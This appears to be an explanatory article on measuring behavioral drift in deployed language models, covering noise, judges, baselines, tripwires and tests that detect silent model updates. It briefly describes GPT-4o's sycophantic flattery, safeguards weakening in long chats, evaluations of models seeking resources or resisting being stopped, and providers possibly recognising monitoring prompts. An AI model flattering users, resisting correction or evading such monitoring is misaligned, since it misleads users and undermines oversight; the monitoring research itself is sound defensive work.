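# Measuring behavioral drift in deployed language models and setting tripwires

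## What it means for a deployed model to drift

Behavioral drift is a change in a language model's behavior after its release. Before release, the developer tests the model for accuracy and for unwanted behavior, such as helping with dangerous requests. But providers later update their models without changing the names, and businesses retrain them for special tasks, so a test passed in May is weak evidence of how the model customers use in June will behave.

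Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a difference between two measurements is little evidence that a model has changed until we know how much repeated measurements of an unchanged model differ. For example, if the measured share of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after retraining, the increase could come from random variation in the replies or from scoring errors. Kaplan compares such a test to a laboratory scale, which nobody should trust before checking it against itself and against known weights.

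### From single replies to a behavior distribution

The same prompt can produce different replies because the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Each drawn token joins the text and affects every later draw. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) therefore treats a reply as one draw from a distribution of possible replies. The paper estimates that distribution by running the same prompt many times in fresh sessions with the same settings, grouping the replies that mean the same thing, and counting the replies in each group. For example, if a model rates the same loan applicant as creditworthy in 93 of 100 runs, anyone can compare a later batch of 100 with that count.

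Most behaviors worth watching show up across many prompts, so measuring them requires scoring the replies on a common scale. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) formally defines the resulting behavior distribution. Let X be a prompt drawn at random from some set, M(X) the model's reply, and B a scoring function that turns a prompt and a reply into a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating. The behavior distribution is the distribution of B(X, M(X)), which is the spread of scores that the model's replies receive on that set of prompts. The scorer, usually called a judge, may be a simple program or another language model.

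Drift is a change in this distribution from a stated baseline, measured on the same prompts. The baseline is the version or period with which later behavior is compared. For a company that keeps training a model after it has passed its safety tests, the baseline might be the version that passed. For a regulator who can reach a certified model only through an API (an interface through which programs send prompts and receive replies), it would be the certified version. Richter and colleagues also allow a tolerance, an amount of change that the auditor accepts, and test whether the distance between the old and new distributions exceeds it.

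The score distribution depends on the prompts, the model and the scorer, but only a change in the model counts as drift. If an operator switches to a newer judge for scoring halfway through the year, the scores will move even if the model hasn't changed. A judge whose flaws stay constant distorts the comparison less. Kaplan argues that its biases cancel when it rates the model before and after a change, unless the change affects only things the judge can't detect.

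When the score is pass or fail, the failure rate describes the whole distribution. Scores with more than two possible values need a measure of the distance between distributions. One measure that Garcia-Lorite and Merino use is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It measures the size of a change but not whether the change is an improvement, so a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% and a fall from 3% to 2% both give a distance of 0.01.

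### Where drift comes from

The most obvious cause of drift is a change in the served system, which is everything between the user's message and the reply. It includes the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the token probabilities), the system prompt (instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and the software that runs the model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also includes the documents that a system retrieves and the tools that it calls.

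New weights caused the best-known case of drift. In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. This habit of pleasing the user is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively traces it to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

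Behavior can change just as noticeably when the weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, all outside the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It had also introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for an hour. On every later turn, the bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its choices. Finally, the company had added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, which later testing linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation. The complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.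 The API was unaffected, so daily test questions sent to it would have missed the decline that Claude Code users were correctly reporting. To detect such changes, tests have to go through the same product as users' messages.

A model's behavior can also shift as a conversation grows, even when nobody has changed the served system. The model computes each token from the text so far, so its input at the hundredth message is very different from its input at the first. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations: ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for milder shifts in long programming sessions. They copied a real session at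 several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and compared the answers with those the same model gave after meaningless filler of equal length. Asked for its favorite programming language, a model that disclaims preferences in a fresh chat might answer "Python" during a session. In 17 of 23 models, the score for an assistant-like manner fell by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Stored memory carries the effect from one conversation into the next. As *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes, a memory system extracts short notes from a user's conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant when the user returns, and formats them for the new conversation. The weights are again the same, but two users who type the same question may get different answers. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 queries designed to elicit sycophancy, with and without stored memories. Removing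 the memories reduced sycophancy substantially in all five, though a failure rate of about 30% remained.

The baseline has to match the cause of the drift. For an update, the baseline is the previous version. For a long conversation, it is the same model at the start of a new conversation, and for memory, it is the same model with its memory empty. A daily test of single questions in new sessions includes no long contexts or stored notes, so its scores can stay flat while behavior gets worse in long conversations or conversations that use memory.

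### When the questions change and the model does not

Failures can also become more common because users have started to ask different things. Take an invented assistant that fails on 8% of medical questions and on 1% of all others. If medical questions make up 10% of its traffic, the overall failure rate is

0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.7%.

If their share grows to 20%, the rate becomes

0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.4%.

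A deployed model's failure rate can rise even when the model hasn't changed. If a model fails on 8% of medical questions and 1% of all others, an increase in medical questions from 10% to 20% of traffic raises its overall failure rate from 1.7% to 2.4%, or by about 40%. The overall rate also reaches 2.4% if medical questions stay at 10% of traffic but the model gets worse and fails on 15% of them. The extra failures affect users in both cases, but an operator who watches only the overall rate cannot tell which has happened. Restoring the old version would fix the drift in the model but not the change in traffic. Machine-learning researchers have often called a changed mix of inputs drift too, but a separate name, prompt shift, is useful because the two problems need different remedies.

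More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), so the medical share in the example is plausible. The mix of requests can also change quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image tool in April 2026, and that in France and Czechia the share of messages from people over 35 grew by more than ten percentage points in a year.

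*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure prompt shift and its effect. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum grouped the prompts by date, type of user (early or late adopter, light or heavy use) and place, then built 192 settings that each train a model on one group and test it on another. One of their measures for comparing groups was MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two collections of text from 0 to 1. Pairs of random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. Samples from different periods scored 0.54, from different types of user 0.61, and from different places only 0.05.

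To measure how a change in prompts affects reply quality, researchers trained three small open models on each of 27 sets of prompts, producing 81 models. GPT-4o then compared each model's replies with those of a model trained on data from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts. Models trained on data from a different period lost 44% of comparisons. The figure was 88% for a different user group and 88% for a different place, giving an average of 73% across the three.

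The 88% loss rate means that the judge preferred the reply of a rival with better-matched training in 88% of comparisons, not that the model failed on 88% of questions or became worse than it was. Across time, the shifted models won 37% of comparisons. That gap was modest, perhaps because both competitors had trained on data from the same early months. MAUVE also predicted loss rates poorly across different kinds of split. By its measure, user groups differed slightly less than time periods did, yet the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. Some of the geographic gap may come from language, because one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French even though Seegmiller and Preum restricted the study to English prompts. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and were each trained on a narrow slice of users, so unfamiliar prompts may well hurt them more than they would hurt a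 large general assistant.

Statistical tests can help separate prompt shift from drift after the fact. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for testing whether accuracy fell because the mix of inputs changed or because outcomes changed on similar inputs. In one trial, accuracy was 1.3% lower on online comments that mentioned women than on the rest, and the method gave evidence of a difference in the mix but none of a difference in outcomes.

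Probes are a simpler remedy. A probe is a test prompt that measures one behavior. If an operator always draws probes from the same pool in the same proportions, a change in traffic doesn't affect the result. The drawback is that the pool can become less representative as traffic changes. Suppose medical questions still make up 10% of the probes but have grown to 20% of real traffic, and the model's failure rate on them then rises from 8% to 15%. The overall failure rate will rise by 0.7 percentage points on the probes but by 1.4 in real traffic. The operator therefore needs to monitor traffic as well, if only to know when the pool no longer resembles it.

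### Alarms and tripwires

In another invented example, an operator tests an assistant with 500 new, independent probes every day. When healthy, the assistant fails 2% of them, or 10 a day on average. It may later drift to failing 3%, or 15 a day on average. The daily count varies by chance even when the assistant hasn't drifted, so the operator needs a rule for when to act.

An alarm occurs when a measurement crosses a threshold that triggers an investigation. If the operator sets the threshold at 15 failures in a day, a healthy model will reach it on about one day in twelve, causing a false alarm each time. A model that has drifted to a 3% failure rate will reach it on only a little more than half of days, and the rule will miss the drift on the rest. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts false alarms to about one a year, but the rule then catches the drifted model on only about one day in eight.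 Rules that combine evidence from several days, such as the control charts long used in factories, offer a better trade-off, although every rule must balance false alarms against slow detection.

A tripwire is a threshold, fixed in advance, that triggers a halt, restriction or rollback of the model when crossed. It can use the same measurements as an alarm, but a mistake does far more harm, because a tripwire that fires on a healthy model takes the assistant away from everyone who relies on it, while a false alarm only wastes some engineers' afternoon. Less drastic responses are possible, including fallback to another system, human review and the suspension of a single feature, all of which Xie lists.

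OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It completed the release on a Friday, watched the results over the weekend and began the rollback on Monday. A tripwire on the evaluations used to approve releases would not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy. Even if one had, somebody would still have had to decide beforehand how much sycophancy was too much. Anyone setting a tripwire likewise has to work out which quantities track drift and justify the level that triggers a halt.

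## How much an unchanged model differs from itself

Even when the invented assistant hasn't changed, its daily count of failures varies around the average of 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, so anything from 7 to 13 is ordinary. The difference between two days' counts varies more, with a standard deviation of 4.4 failures, or 0.9 percentage points. That is almost as large as the drift from 2% to 3% that the operator wants to catch.

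### Random replies and busy servers

Most of the variation comes from picking tokens at random, which operators can adjust with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

An unchanged model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0, the number of distinct replies was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. At 0.7 it was 99% for both. A perfectly repeatable model would still give one distinct reply, which is 3% of 30 runs or 5% of 20, so Llama was close to repeatable at temperature 0. Swapping in synonyms or rephrasing the prompts raised the temperature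 0 figures to 57% for GPT-4o mini and 27% for Llama. This variation, which Nicholson calls drift, is better understood as the noise against which drift has to be measured. The measure compares only wording, so two replies that give the same gardening advice in different words count as distinct.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. The company asked a large Qwen model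 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slowed the server (a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26), and customers who reach a model through an API can't apply it themselves.

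Changes in the wording of a model's replies often don't affect its score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared replies to grade-school math problems with and without prefix caching, a shortcut that reuses earlier computations when prompts begin the same way. The text changed on 34 to 47% of prompts, but average accuracy barely changed, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

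Changing the serving software can matter much more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same hardware at temperature 0, one request at a time, and changed only the program that served them. One 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on the math problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. Most gaps were far smaller. A Qwen model's scores on the same problems varied by only 0.4 points between programs. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, varied by 8.9 points.

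Server load varies throughout the day, so its effects tend to average out over many tests. If an operator changes the serving software between the baseline and a later test, asking more questions won't average out the resulting shift. For users, that shift is real drift in the served system. To find out whether the weights have changed, the operator has to run both versions on the same servers with the same software.

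### The judge matters less than it seems

A judge adds noise when it scores the same reply differently at different times. When Kaplan had a judge score 600 stored replies twice, the two labels matched 98.5% of the time. In comparisons between two versions of a model, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96%. An earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), found similar shares, 8% and 12%, for a judge that rated replies on a seven-point scale. Using more questions would therefore improve precision, while a better judge would barely change it.

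*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Three judges rated the safety of 141 replies, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. In tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53 to 70% too small.

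The two findings are compatible because Messing studied how much the absolute share of safe replies would change with a different judge, while Kaplan used the same judge for both versions of a model, so the judge's biases mostly canceled out. If the judge has to be replaced, the operator can have the new one rescore the old replies, as long as they were saved.

Even a fixed judge can get the size of a drift wrong. Kaplan's judge of medical advice flagged only 77% of answers known to be harmful, and no correct ones. If a similar judge scored the invented assistant, a real rise in failures from 2% to 3% would appear as a rise from about 1.5% to 2.3%. The judge would detect the rise but understate it, so a tripwire meant to fire at a true rate of 3% would fire too late.

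### Six paraphrases are not six questions

The choice of questions also adds noise, since one day's sample may happen to be harder than another's. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between replies to the same question.

Across many pairs of models and many tests, scores usually varied more between replies to the same question than between questions. Averaging several replies to each question reduces the first kind of variation but not the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two replies per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds.

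Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs, because it changes the behavior being measured and can widen the differences between questions' average scores. A question the model gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions.

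A better way to reduce noise is pairing, which means giving both versions the same questions and comparing them question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that reliably telling two models apart requires a difference of 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and only 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. The invented assistant gets fresh questions every day, so it loses this benefit, but its results apply to the whole pool the operator draws from. Scores on a fixed set could rise or fall in ways peculiar to that set.

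Paraphrasing a question yields more replies but not much more evidence. An assistant that doesn't know the safe dose of a medicine will probably fail all six wordings of a question about it, and those six failures reflect one gap in its knowledge. Statisticians account for this with clustered standard errors, which grow when scores within a group of related questions rise and fall together. Miller applied them to DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and got a standard error 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gave. Since the variance is the square of the standard error, the test's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

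Kaplan found a similar but smaller effect with six paraphrases per question. Correlation between replies to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 180 replies could be as informative as only 60 independent ones. To account for this, the analysis repeatedly draws random samples of whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and recalculates the drift each time.

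### Calibrating a drift test

Kaplan's October 2026 method uses the same questions to measure the noise and to look for drift. The experiments covered two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task required. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six paraphrases. A further 35 questions, each with only one wording, were harmful requests that the model should refuse. Drift was the change in the percentage of acceptable answers.

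The first step is a null test, in which the same model answers every probe twice. The true difference between the two sets of replies is zero, even if the judge is biased. Kaplan ran this test on 40 model configurations. On self-interest, two runs of the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points, while the average signed difference across all 40 was only 0.6. About 2 of the 40 95% intervals for each measure should exclude zero by chance. The actual counts were 2 for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests, so the intervals were about as wide as they should have been.

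A null test can also expose bugs. In the earlier study, Kaplan ran a model through speculative decoding, in which a smaller model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the full model's output probabilities unchanged. Any difference in quality had to come from a mistake in the setup, and the test revealed two such mistakes.

The null test's main weakness is that it captures only noise that varies between its two runs. If both runs use one server, it misses differences between servers. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. Removing replies that took no position shrank one gap from 2.8 points to 0.3, which suggests that a few confused replies caused most of it. An operator whose tests run on several servers at different times of day should run the null test across the same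 servers and times.

A broken test that always showed zero drift would pass the null test, so Kaplan also created drift on purpose. Kaplan trained the models further on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, and compared each with a model trained only on correct answers, because even harmless extra training can change behavior. The test detected the drift, although the result for Qwen depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before answering. Deliberate changes of known size are better evidence that a test gets the direction of drift right than that it gets the amount right. In the earlier study, Kaplan used two deliberately weakened versions of a model as controls. The test ranked them correctly, but the losses were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new run included harder problems.

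The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, and it equals 2.8 standard errors. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all measurements would fall short of that threshold. Another 0.84 standard errors of drift raises the chance of detection to 80%. For a 90% chance, the minimum detectable drift is 1.16 times as large. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

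The table gives Kaplan's results in percentage points, for comparisons that found little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

On self-interest, the test can detect the smallest drift in Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time and so its scores vary little. Llama gave acceptable answers about 63% of the time, and the variance of a yes-or-no score is nearly five times as large at 63% as at 95%. But a model near the top of the scale has little room to improve, and small declines may not show, so Kaplan advises writing questions that a model neither always passes nor always fails. Short safety tests can easily miss drift on harmful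 requests. With 35 questions and reasoning off, the test would miss a 10-point fall in Qwen's refusals more than half the time.

When a test finds no significant drift, the model may not have changed, or the test may have been too weak to tell. An equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the drift, helps to distinguish the two. In one Qwen comparison, the score fell by 1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was 2.9 points. In a Llama comparison, it fell by 2.2 points with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2, so the bound was 8.6. Neither fall was significant, yet only the Qwen result rules out a drift of 5 points. If the invented assistant failed 10 questions on each of two days, the bound would be about 1.5 points, so the operator still couldn't rule out a drift from 2% to 3%.

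Kaplan calculated these bounds after the experiments and had not fixed the 5-point benchmark in advance. The earlier study set its limit, 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, before the run. The order matters because an operator who chooses the tolerance after seeing the interval can pick one that the model passes. The numbers come from two small models and three sets of questions, so other operators should use the same procedure but measure their own noise.

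### What rare failures cost to measure

Rare failures need very large samples. For yes-or-no outcomes and independent replies, the number needed from each model is approximately

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% in Kaplan's example, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.00398 + 0.00892) / 0.005² ≈ 4,000.

A study would therefore need about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the replies came from paraphrases that tripled the variance, it would need about 12,000. Kaplan points out that published misalignment rates for open models are often below 1% and that one prominent evaluation has only eight questions. Thousands of replies to those eight questions would measure behavior on them precisely but provide only weak evidence about behavior on other questions.

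For the invented assistant, telling a 2% rate from a 3% rate takes about 3,800 questions before the change and as many after, or nearly eight days of testing each time. If the operator already knows the healthy rate almost exactly from a long record, only the new measurement is noisy. About 1,750 new questions are then enough, which takes three and a half days.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A long record of a healthy model is useful only if that model remains the baseline. Many operators will find it more natural to compare each update with the version it replaces, which is called a rolling baseline. A fixed baseline stays at one chosen version, such as the one that passed the original safety tests.

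Small changes can accumulate unnoticed under a rolling baseline. Suppose the operator accepts any update that raises the assistant's failure rate by no more than 0.5 points. In the worst case, ten accepted updates would raise the rate by 5 points, such as from 2% to 7%. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.5 points, the typical total change would be about 1.6 points. But updates often share a cause, such as a training signal that rewards pleasing the user, and may then all move the rate in the same direction.

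The small steps are also much harder to measure than their sum. By the formula above, telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 questions per version, or nearly four weeks at 500 a day. Telling 2% from 7% takes about 270, or about half a day.

Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, so effectiveness declines over successive rounds. *A victim of its own progress*, on trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss of effectiveness at least partly on the original comparison with a placebo, which then serves as a fixed baseline.

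*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep, the gradual loss of accuracy over a series of approved software updates. One simple policy compares every update with the first approved version, and another with the currently approved version. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that didn't limit errors over the whole series of updates. Policies that limited these errors reduced bio-creep substantially while still approving most of the useful improvements.

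A fixed baseline can miss the loss of later improvements. If updates cut the assistant's failure rate from 2% to 1% and another update then doubles it, a comparison with the original version shows no change. A rolling baseline would reveal the loss and identify the update responsible, so engineers would know what to undo.

US rules for medical devices take a middle course. The FDA has told manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version it most recently cleared, even if they have made other changes since, so the baseline moves only when the FDA clears a new version. According to a summary by the law firm AGG, *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, manufacturers must also assess multiple changes both separately and together.

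An operator of a language model can test the new version, the previous one and the approved one on the same questions at the same time. Comparing the new version with the previous one helps find the cause of a change. Comparing it with the approved version is a better basis for a tripwire, because this measures how far the model has moved from behavior that somebody accepted. The operator might allow a change of 0.5 points per update but no more than 1 point from the approved version.

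Daily monitoring has the same problem even without updates. If an operator compares today's failures with the average of the past 30 days, a slow decline in performance raises that average, so more failures count as normal. A fixed reference period avoids this.

Fixed baselines need some upkeep. A provider may withdraw the old version, so the operator should collect a large set of its replies while it can still be queried. If the operator deliberately makes the assistant more cautious about medical questions, its behavior will differ permanently from the old baseline. It then makes sense to approve the new version and adopt it as the baseline, while keeping a record of the total change since the original.

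## Detecting that the served model has changed at all

Checking whether the system has changed since last month is easier than checking whether failures have risen from 2% to 3%, and it requires no judge or questions about medicine. An operator collects two samples of replies to the same prompts and tests whether one system could have produced both. Because any difference counts, the operator can use whichever prompts reveal differences most efficiently, even ones no customer would send.

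Detecting a change in the served model matters most to people who use a model hosted by someone else. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an undisclosed update, the model a company names in its compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using, which weakens the link between published evaluations and the deployed system.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal statistical test. The tester samples replies from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then counts, for pairs of replies to the same prompt, the positions at which the two texts agree. If both systems are the same, an API reply should match a trusted reply about as well as two trusted replies match each other. The statistic is

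distance = average match within sample 1 + average match within sample 2 − 2 × average match between the samples.

The tester compares this distance with the results of many null tests on the trusted copy. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that software can recognize the text.

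Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint is one provider's address for one model. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed detectably from those generated with Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but auditing hundreds of endpoints every hour would be expensive.

### One letter in, one token out

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost about a thousandfold by looking at numbers instead of text. Some APIs return, along with each token, the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token. The method has five steps:

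1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat this N times in each of the two periods to be compared. In the benchmark, N was 10.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
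5. Shuffle the 2N readings, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. The share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

The last step is called a permutation test. Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and have −0.54, −1.10 and −3.16 now. The absolute differences are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.16, so S is 0.10. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce an S at least that large, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester can conclude that something has changed.

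The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, for the same reasons that replies vary at temperature 0. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages. Temperature adds no noise, since the method ignores which token is sampled.

A single-letter prompt can reveal an update to, say, medical advice, because retraining or quantizing a model usually changes all of its weights, which affects its output on almost any prompt. Longer prompts helped very little. The longest one tested, at 33 tokens, did about one percentage point better than the shortest.

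Log probabilities also contain much more information than sampled tokens. Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 50% to 51%. Detecting this reliably from sampled tokens alone takes about 39,000 replies from each version, by the sample-size formula used above for rare failures. The token's log probability rises from −0.693 to −0.673, and a few readings will show the change if the server noise is small enough.

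### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change each method can detect. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, ranging from barely changed to ruined. Some copies get between 1 and 512 steps of further training on ordinary chat data, others lose a fraction of their weights, and others have random noise added to every weight. The benchmark used five open models of up to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 copies.

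The benchmark score, the AUC, is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | Score | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

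The cost difference is clear, but the lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 versus 0.802 to 0.944). The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, so a test with ten readings on each side needs 20 hours of data.

Log probability tracking had the clearest advantage on small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while model equality testing needed half the weights to be removed. It also reliably detected a single step of ordinary further training. All the methods struggled with LoRA, a popular kind of training that adds a small set of new weights and needs fewer computing resources. One LoRA step changed a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did, so a light LoRA update could easily go unnoticed.

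### Watching 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models. The company hosting an open-weight model can alter the software, precision or hardware even though the published weights stay the same, so these models may be less stable than users might expect.

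Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, which explains only part of that imbalance. OpenAI and xAI endpoints had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of tracking (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year). The other eight providers had 36 suspected changes in about 33 endpoint-years, roughly ten times the rate.

These changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked about some earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

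The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognize the monitoring prompt and handle it differently, or refuse such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

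### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

For endpoints that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

A tie is useful because low temperatures magnify any departure from it. If only two tokens are in contention, the model picks the first with probability

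p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)),

where T is the temperature and the gap is the difference between the tokens' raw scores, before the software converts them into probabilities. Suppose an update turns an exact tie into a gap of 0.01. At temperature 1, p rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous sample to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. The same tiny update has turned a coin toss into a near certainty.

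On a prompt with a clear favorite, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. If the gap starts at 1, then at temperature 0.01 the model almost always picks the favorite, and it still does if the gap grows to 1.01.

Chauvin and colleagues prove this contrast for small changes to models in general. With two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a single reply comes to approximately

p(1 − p) × (change in gap)² / T².

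At a tie, p(1 − p) equals 1/4 at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. With a clear favorite, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. At low temperature, most prompts are therefore useless for detecting a change, while a few are extremely sensitive to one.

Rounding and noise on busy servers make near-ties act like ties, even though exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen. To find these border inputs, the researchers sent each endpoint up to 2,000 very short prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and kept those that produced more than one first token. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

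The tester then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a baseline. A later check needs only three replies to each input, or 15 tokens in all. On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, this method scored about 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The next best method that also used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67.

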